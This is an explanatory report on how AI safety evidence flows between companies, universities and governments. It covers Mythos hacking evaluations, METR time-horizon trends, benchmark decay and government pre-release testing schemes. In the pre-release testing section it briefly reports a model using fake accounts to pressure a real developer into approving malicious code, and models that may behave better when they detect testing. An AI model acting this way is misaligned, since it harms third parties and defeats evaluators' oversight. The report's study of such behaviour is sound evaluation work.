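# Feedback between universities, companies and governments in AI safety research

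## What companies, universities and governments each know about AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence can cause serious harm, through misuse or its own failures, and how to prevent that harm. Most of the work happens in universities, independent institutes, government agencies and the companies that build the most advanced systems. Each group knows things that the others need. A company is the first to see what its new model can do. An intelligence agency may know which attackers would like to use the model, and a university laboratory may have worked for years on a method that would make it safer. This knowledge is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and it has to reach them soon because AI changes from month to month.

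Most of this research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and summarising contracts. Developers train these models on vast amounts of data instead of programming each ability, and they often cannot predict what a model will be able to do. They therefore run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Pre-release testing is evaluation by outsiders before the developer offers the model to customers or the public. The developer usually publishes a system card at release, which reports the model's test results and safeguards. Customers can use most frontier models only through a company's servers, but anyone can download, run and study an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine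 its behaviour.

Four organisations come up repeatedly in this field. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, is a government research body that tests frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the US Commerce Department's testing centre. It has completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is an independent organisation that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading developers share safety information.

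### What each group holds and lacks

Companies know the most about their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to review, describes what developers know and outsiders do not: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. They hold the records of misuse too, because they are the ones who detect criminals using their products and close the accounts.

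Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a full description of their training data would help competitors and might help attackers. But training data directly affects safety. Researchers have shown that filtering it can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and outsiders who do not know what a model was trained on will struggle to judge whether its developer filtered the data. A company's own account of its product is also limited evidence, because extra testing can lose the company market share, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

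University researchers are valuable judges in large part because they usually have no model to sell. They also come from a wider range of fields. Alayande, a researcher writing about an AI policy summit in Stockholm, points to scholars from the arts, humanities, social sciences and health sciences who now contribute to AI research on both technical and ethical questions. This range matters because some failures appear only when researchers study how people use a system. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. University researchers can also study one question for years without interrupting the work for a product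 launch.

Universities lack access and money. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so no academic group can rebuild a frontier model to check a company's claims. Open-weight models ease the problem because researchers can freely examine their internals, but the findings may not apply to a company's unreleased model.

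Governments can compel developers to disclose information or withdraw a model. The European Union's AI Act and a California law on frontier AI require developers to share some information about risks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, mentions that the Trump administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. Governments also hold classified information about hostile states and criminal groups, and test results are hard to interpret without it. A model that helps with one step of an attack is more dangerous if one of these groups is stuck on that step. Finally, governments have a public mandate, which developers lack even though a developer that releases a model decides for everyone how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established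 mechanism for checking such decisions before release.

Governments are weaker on the technical side. Many institutions struggle to build the expertise to engage with AI research, and even those that have it may depend on the companies' goodwill. For example, CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that these agreements concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

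Even if companies, universities and governments shared everything they know, large gaps would remain. Nobody can yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so everyone could miss a dangerous ability.

### One finding on its way round

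A finding has to pass through several people before it changes anything. When a capability appears in a model, someone with access tests it and shares or publishes the result. Others summarise the result, and officials decide what to do. Their decision creates new duties, funds and questions, some of which go back to researchers. The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, show how long this process can take and where it can fail.

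A company normally discovers a model's capabilities during training or internal testing, and it largely decides how long to wait before telling anyone else. If it keeps the model to itself and no law requires it to report, the feedback between companies, universities and governments never starts. In this case, Anthropic did announce the model, and UK AISI had early access to it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

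The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test used simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

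UK AISI acknowledged that its tests could overstate or understate the model's abilities. The simulated networks had no active defenders and little defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. But the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. The model also failed to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which was built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its skill with industrial systems remains unknown.

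The result was public within a week, and the software developer Willison (2026) discussed it on 14 April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. The April failure was out of date by 13 May, when UK AISI announced that a newer version of Mythos had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

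In the United States, feedback seems to have broken down at the publication stage. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Four days later, his office issued a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). One recipient of the letter was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Gizmodo, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, names him among the officials who gave the order. Under such an order, an agency can still test models and brief other officials, but a university group cannot check its method, and a rival company cannot learn whether its own model has a problem the agency found in another.

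Blogs and newspapers reported the UK result within days, but a short summary easily loses the conditions of the test. "It can take over a corporate network" is a much bigger claim than three successes in ten attempts against a simulated network that nobody was defending. Careful syntheses take far longer. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February and draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover Mythos. It came out 13 months after the previous edition, and at that interval the next full edition would arrive in March 2027, 11 months after the test.

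President Trump made the decision on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, by signing an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions neither Mythos nor UK AISI, so the timing is consistent with this finding having prompted it but does not prove that it did. Such decisions can also be reversed. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded an October 2023 order that, according to the Congressional Research Service, contained some tasks similar to those in the new one.

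The order gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their cyber defences and form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It gave them 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It directed the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for research on detecting vulnerabilities with AI. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

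The order also raised a good research question: how capable at hacking must a model be before the government treats it as a special case? Outside researchers will find it hard to help answer it. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August, 17 weeks after the announcement of Mythos, that the resulting scheme would stay private. According to Fortune (2026), neither the public nor much of the industry knew the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Feedback was now flowing between the government and a handful of companies, but not to universities.

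One reason to keep such a threshold secret is that it may reveal what the government knows about attacks. But *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) names carefully defined risk thresholds as something even competitors may gain from sharing, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. More than 100 participants from universities, companies and governments helped draft this list of research priorities. UK AISI announced in the same post as the April results that future tests would add active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack.

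### Why law and research fall out of step

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than law. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. As a result, some rules no longer fit the technology they cover, and some new problems have no rule at all. As an example of outdated rules, Bengio and colleagues point to several governance schemes that decide which models need extra precautions by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by spending more computing power when the model answers a question, and a threshold based on training does not count that.

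Officials also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Faster lawmaking would not remove this difficulty, because evidence about harm takes time to gather. In April 2026 officials knew that Mythos could take over an undefended network, but not whether it could take over a defended one, and the tests that might have shown this did not yet exist.

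Even good evidence may fail to reach policymakers. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* traces the best-known explanation, the "two communities" account, to work by Caplan in 1979 and Dunn in 1980. It holds that academics and policymakers have few connections, follow different rules, speak different languages and work for different rewards. Researchers gain by publishing new, carefully qualified findings, while officials need answers in time for a decision, so both can act sensibly and still not help each other. The account has critics, and although scholars broadly agree that universities produce far more research than policymakers want, they disagree about why and about what would help.

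Evidence from AI partly supports this account. Participants at the Stockholm summit identified the gap between researchers and policymakers as the biggest they faced, and Alayande adds that such summits too often leave out legislators and other decision-makers. Inviting them is contentious because some researchers fear for their neutrality. But the account assumes that universities hold the knowledge and officials fail to pick it up. Companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models. They are a third community with its own rewards, and better relations between professors and civil servants will not get them to share what they know.

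### Bodies that answer to both sides

One institutional remedy, the boundary organisation, comes from environmental policy. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes it as a body that stands between science and politics and meets three conditions. People from both sides take part, usually with professional mediators. It gives them something that each side can use for its own purposes, as a scientist uses a patent to establish priority and a politician uses it to show that research yields a return. And it is separately accountable to each side.

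Accountability is the hard part, and American agricultural extension shows how it can work. A county educator takes research findings from the state's agricultural college to farmers and brings the farmers' problems back to the scientists. The college employs the educator, but an elected county committee helps set the programme and can recommend hiring or firing, so the educator is accountable to both the college and the county.

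The Health Effects Institute is closer to the situation in AI, because it dealt with an industry and a regulator that did not trust each other's science. In the late 1970s, US carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency were fighting over the health effects of exhaust fumes. The institute's founders persuaded each side to pay half of its budget, about $3 million each, and gave control to an independent board. The sponsors say what they need to know. A research committee turns those needs into projects and helps choose the investigators, and a separate review committee publishes its critique alongside each final report. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences judged the institute's research to be of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. Delays would be a bigger problem in AI, because a developer may have replaced a frontier model by the time a study of it appears, while a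 late study of exhaust fumes can still inform the next standard.

Guston and colleagues examined five candidate boundary organisations to see whether the idea was plausible, not to prove that such organisations work. One cautionary example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and kept a reputation for neutrality by answering to both parties. Congress still closed it in 1995, largely to show that it could cut spending.

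Neither UK AISI nor CAISI meets the third condition for a boundary organisation. Both need companies to give them access, but they answer to governments. The Frontier Model Forum answers to its member companies. The *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to meeting the condition, since governments nominate its advisory panel, companies comment on drafts and academics lead the writing. However, its writers have full discretion over the text, and neither companies nor universities have the kind of control over it that a county committee has over its educator.

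## How quickly evidence about AI goes out of date

People who set up an exchange of evidence about AI have to choose a refresh interval, the time between updates of the shared evidence. They need a specific number, whereas the National Academy of Sciences could tell the Health Effects Institute that its research was not timely enough without saying how many months would have been acceptable. The interval depends on how fast models improve and how long results take to reach someone who can use them.

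### Measuring how fast models improve

The best-known estimate of the speed comes from METR and is based on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times also assume someone new to the job. A freelancer with no knowledge of the project could do a two-hour task in two hours, but an employee who knew the project might need much less.

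METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, 228 of them in the version it used for most of 2026. A program marks each answer as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to:

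p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The curve smooths over very uneven performance. METR originally estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

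Plotting each model's horizon against its release date shows how long the horizon takes to double. This doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The latest estimate, from METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

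The same update warns that progress is getting harder to measure. One reason is that long tasks are scarce and expensive. In January, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost a million dollars.

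With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis make a large difference to the estimated horizon. METR found that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when it left out the tasks that were already public. METR also tried altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper.

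A refresh interval depends on the doubling time, not the exact horizon, and an error that inflates every horizon by the same proportion leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different treatments of the human timings. These changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

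### Setting a refresh interval

Let L be the number of months between measuring a fact and publishing it, and U the number of months between editions. On publication day the evidence is L months old, and just before the next edition it is L + U months old. If people consult it evenly over that period, the average evidence age (the time between the measurement of a fact and its use in a decision) is:

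A = L + U/2

If horizons double every D months, the leading models' horizon grows during that time by a factor of:

2^(A/D)

The lags in the following table are illustrative. The outer columns use METR's slowest and fastest estimates from January (196 and 89 days), converted to months.

| Case | Evidence age | Growth if D = 6.4 | Growth if D = 3.6 | Growth if D = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update every four months, L = 1 | 3 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
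| Yearly report, L = 2 | 8 months | 2.4 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Law that takes effect 18 months after the measurement | 18 months | 7 | 32 | about 70 |

Shorter delays make the evidence less outdated and make it easier to predict how outdated it will be. The growth factor is at most 2 for the four-monthly update, whichever doubling time is right, but it could be 7 or 70 for the law, so the law's drafters cannot simply allow for the growth in advance.

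The evidence is sometimes more out of date than the average suggests. Someone who reads the yearly report just before its replacement appears is using evidence that is 14 months old, and horizons have grown almost 15-fold since the measurement.

An organiser can turn the formula round. If decision-makers can tolerate growth by a factor of F, the longest acceptable interval is:

U = 2(D × log₂F − L)

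With D = 3.6 months, a delay of L = 1 month between measurement and publication, and a tolerance of 2 for the average factor, editions can be at most 5.2 months apart. Keeping someone who reads an edition just before the next one appears within a factor of 2 would require an edition every 2.6 months. Each month cut from L allows two more months between editions, so shortening the delay often takes fewer resources than publishing more often. If L exceeds 3.6 months, no schedule can keep the average factor down to 2.

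### How long results really take

A lag of one month is realistic for a well-staffed tester that publishes on its own website. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check whether the model cheated. UK AISI had early access to Mythos, which helped it publish results within a week of Anthropic's announcement. METR added Mythos to its chart on 8 May, 31 days after the announcement. METR skips some important models and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record. The lag is longer for a group that can study only open-weight models, because these trail the frontier by months.

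The yearly report in the table matches the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared about two months after its evidence cut-off and about 12 months after the previous edition. These intervals give an average age of 8 months and a growth factor of 4.7.

Peer review, in which other researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, takes much longer. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months. This is one researcher's rough estimate, but if it is right, a group that spends one month testing a model and three months waiting for a conference has a lag of four months, which is longer than one doubling.

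Many researchers therefore post their papers as preprints, before peer review. Transformer reports that even senior machine-learning researchers have largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, and that some safety researchers publish first on internet forums. Work published this way gets less scrutiny. The article cites critics who fear that a small, close-knit group may read too much into signs of "scheming" by AI systems, as researchers on ape language did with their animals 50 years ago. A sensible compromise is to publish the scores and the method immediately and send the method for review, since it will still be in use when the reviewers finish.

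Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three under consideration at a time. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools had made papers much quicker to produce, and volunteer moderators could not keep up. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, but objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions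 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

The submission cap should not delay a large safety group much. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Lone researchers who post frequent short updates are more likely to reach the cap. They might avoid it by revising an existing paper instead, but the blogger could not tell from the announcement whether revisions count.

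### How tests wear out

Tests can go out of date, just as results can. A test is saturated when the best models pass almost all of it, so a stronger model can hardly score higher. A test is contaminated when its questions end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of skill.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say the best scores rose from almost 0% at the beginning of 2024 to about 40% late that year and over 60% by October 2025. They also cite signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems in training. Models' output matched up to 35% of the text of the benchmark's problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro,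 a test designed to limit contamination, the top model without outside tools solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The benchmark had gone from too hard to too unreliable in about two years, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests lower the highest score a model can reach by solving the problems correctly, so scores level off even if models keep improving.

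METR's tasks went out of date faster. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On 8 May, 99 days later, it added Mythos to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart ended there, and METR's harder tasks did not appear until 20 November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown about 3.5-fold during that gap. Testers therefore need to start building the next test when they launch the current one.

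*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes a similar problem in a set of 37 benchmarks that measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas the earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated four. The researchers had to add ten invented benchmarks with longer tasks to produce even a rough estimate of Astra's time horizon.

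Replacing a test can also change the old scores. When METR revised its tasks in January, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models on its list, partly because some were no longer available. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Anyone who records a score should also record the version of the test.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

METR's own results are close to what the formula predicts. On the January 2026 tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.6 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. METR added the two models to its chart six and a half months apart. Horizons grew 3.4-fold in that time, compared with the 3.5-fold growth the formula gives.

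Projecting from the doubling time works much less well across different sets of tasks. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to 68 hours in November, but Kinniment and colleagues report at most 27 hours for public models. The new tasks are harder, so this does not disprove the doubling time, but it does show how risky it is to use a horizon from one test to forecast results on another. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay written after the Opus 4.6 result, argues that agents were unlikely to "still struggle half the time at 24 hour tasks" by the end of 2026. In November, the best public models still failed about half of the tasks that were only slightly longer than that.

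The doubling time can change too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An organiser who fixes an interval for several years assumes that this acceleration will not continue.

A bigger limitation is that the 3.6-month figure describes mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, but judgements about which research to pursue are harder to reward this way. METR's November update included some tasks that require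 this kind of judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison uses projections of METR's results, not the results themselves, but it is a good reason to measure real work separately and update those measurements on their own schedule.

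A doubled time horizon does not mean that a model is twice as capable. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the doublings of recent models are more comparable with one another.

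A time horizon does not measure risk. If horizons have grown 4.7-fold since a report's evidence was collected, the danger may have grown by less or by much more, because it also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has and how well its targets can defend themselves. Even a small improvement in a model matters if it gets attackers past the step where they were stuck. The growth factor is best treated as a reason to reassess the risk.

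Some knowledge lasts much longer than a score. METR has replaced or revised its tasks twice since March 2025, but it still compares models with the time people need to complete tasks. A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and what currently stops them. It can remain valid through several model releases if attackers' aims and defenders' weaknesses stay the same. Lessons about institutions last longest. The Health Effects Institute's way of sharing costs and control dates from around 1980 and is still worth studying. A group that updates everything at the same pace will therefore waste effort on the durable material or let the scores go out of date.

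The formula gives the intervals for scores in the next table. The longer intervals are judgements, because nobody has measured a doubling time for threat models or institutions. All the intervals are upper limits, and an important event should prompt an earlier review.

| Kind of evidence | What makes it out of date | Longest time before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and time horizons of leading models | A new model or a major upgrade | About 5 months if results take a month to publish |
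| Findings about one model's behaviour or safeguards | A new version, or a new way round the safeguards | The next version of that model |
| Test questions and tasks | Saturation, contamination or faulty marking | A check every 3 months, with a replacement already in preparation |
| The doubling time | A change in the pace of AI research, or a new set of tasks | 6 months |
| Evidence about real use at work | New products and working habits | 6 to 12 months |
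| Threat models | New attackers or defences, or a model that overcomes a former obstacle | 1 year |
| Test methods | Statistical errors, or tasks that no longer resemble the danger | 1 to 2 years |
| Lessons about institutions | Changes in law, funding or incentives | 3 to 5 years |

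## Testing new models in government before release

If a government tester receives a model a month before release, it can have results ready by the time customers start using the model, and the developer has time to fix what the tester finds. If testing starts at release, any warnings come when the model is already in use. UK AISI and CAISI both test models early, but only because companies let them. This access can easily end, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked two companies to withhold their new models from UK AISI.

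### From agreement to retest

The process starts with an agreement between the developer and the agency about who may use the model, what they may test and whom they may tell. CAISI made its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary arrangements too. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and tells job applicants that it has "priority access to top models".

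The developer and the tester then agree on which version of the model to test. Customers get a model with safeguards, such as training that makes it refuse dangerous requests and filters that block some of its answers. These safeguards make it harder to measure what the model can do, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers use these versions to estimate what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the model. They also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get round.

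On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its filters block some requests about biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive in these areas, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

Developers and government testers both have sensitive information to protect during testing. A model without safeguards would be valuable to a thief, and the developer also wants to protect its trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding many details about models and cyber threats could become targets. If the tester uses the model through the company's servers, the company may be able to see the test questions, so a test that uses classified information needs a classified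 setting. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

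Testers also have to stop the model from doing harm during the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AISI evaluation in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Cutting the test computers off from the internet would prevent this but rule out many realistic tasks. A simulated internet is a reasonable compromise, although a model may notice the simulation and behave better than it would in real use.

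Testers need time for much more than running the model. METR's estimate of one to two weeks for an evaluation is a minimum. A tester with less time will have to rely on tests it already has, even if the best models already score near the maximum on them.

The tester then reports to the developer. A useful report identifies the exact model version, describes the test conditions and includes enough of the model's output for the developer to reproduce each problem. It should also separate what the model did from explanations of why. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. The difference matters for the release decision because a model that behaves well only during tests may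 misbehave once customers have it.

Finally, the developer fixes what it can and the tester retests the model. Some fixes are quick. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Changing how a model behaves can take much longer. The retest should include the original attack and variations on it, because a developer can block the reported attack and leave similar ones open. If testing takes two weeks of a 30-day window, the fixes, the retest and the release decision have to fit into the other 16 days. CAISI's agreements also cover testing after release, so it can check fixes finished after the deadline.

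### What the agreements and the executive order cover

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but that total is weak evidence of how deep the tests went or what developers changed as a result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Agreements with three more companies widened the coverage, but the five companies did not include Meta, for example.

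Agreements also need people to carry them out. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes its American counterpart as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The same story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), gives the agency's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and says the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. A company may reasonably wonder whether such an agency will judge its model on technical grounds alone.

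President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, Executive Order 14409, created another route to early testing. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, in the central role. The text of the order sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities, along with a threshold.
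2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners. The terms must protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against misuse by insiders.
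4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers one week still complies. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and the public release may come later.

The administration finalised the scheme by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, adds that no single official had overall charge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the scheme was still unpublished on 10 September. Cooley's *AI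 Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying risk.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the scheme does not apply to open-weight models. UK AISI estimates that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. An ability that leads the government to review a closed model could therefore appear in an unreviewed open-weight model about half a year later. Governments can freely test an open-weight model after its release, but by then the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

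| | UK AISI's arrangements | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Leading companies that choose to | Five developers by May 2026 | Developers of closed models that accept the invitation |
| What the tests cover | Risks to national security and public safety, and the strength of safeguards | Mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
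| When testing happens | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Main gap | No legal power to demand a model | Developers that have not signed | Open-weight models and every danger except hacking |

None of these arrangements lets the tester block a release. UK AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

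### Who checks the NSA's standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice. The order requires the NSA's director to consult others, including the head of CISA and the president's science adviser, but they are all government officials, and several helped design the process.

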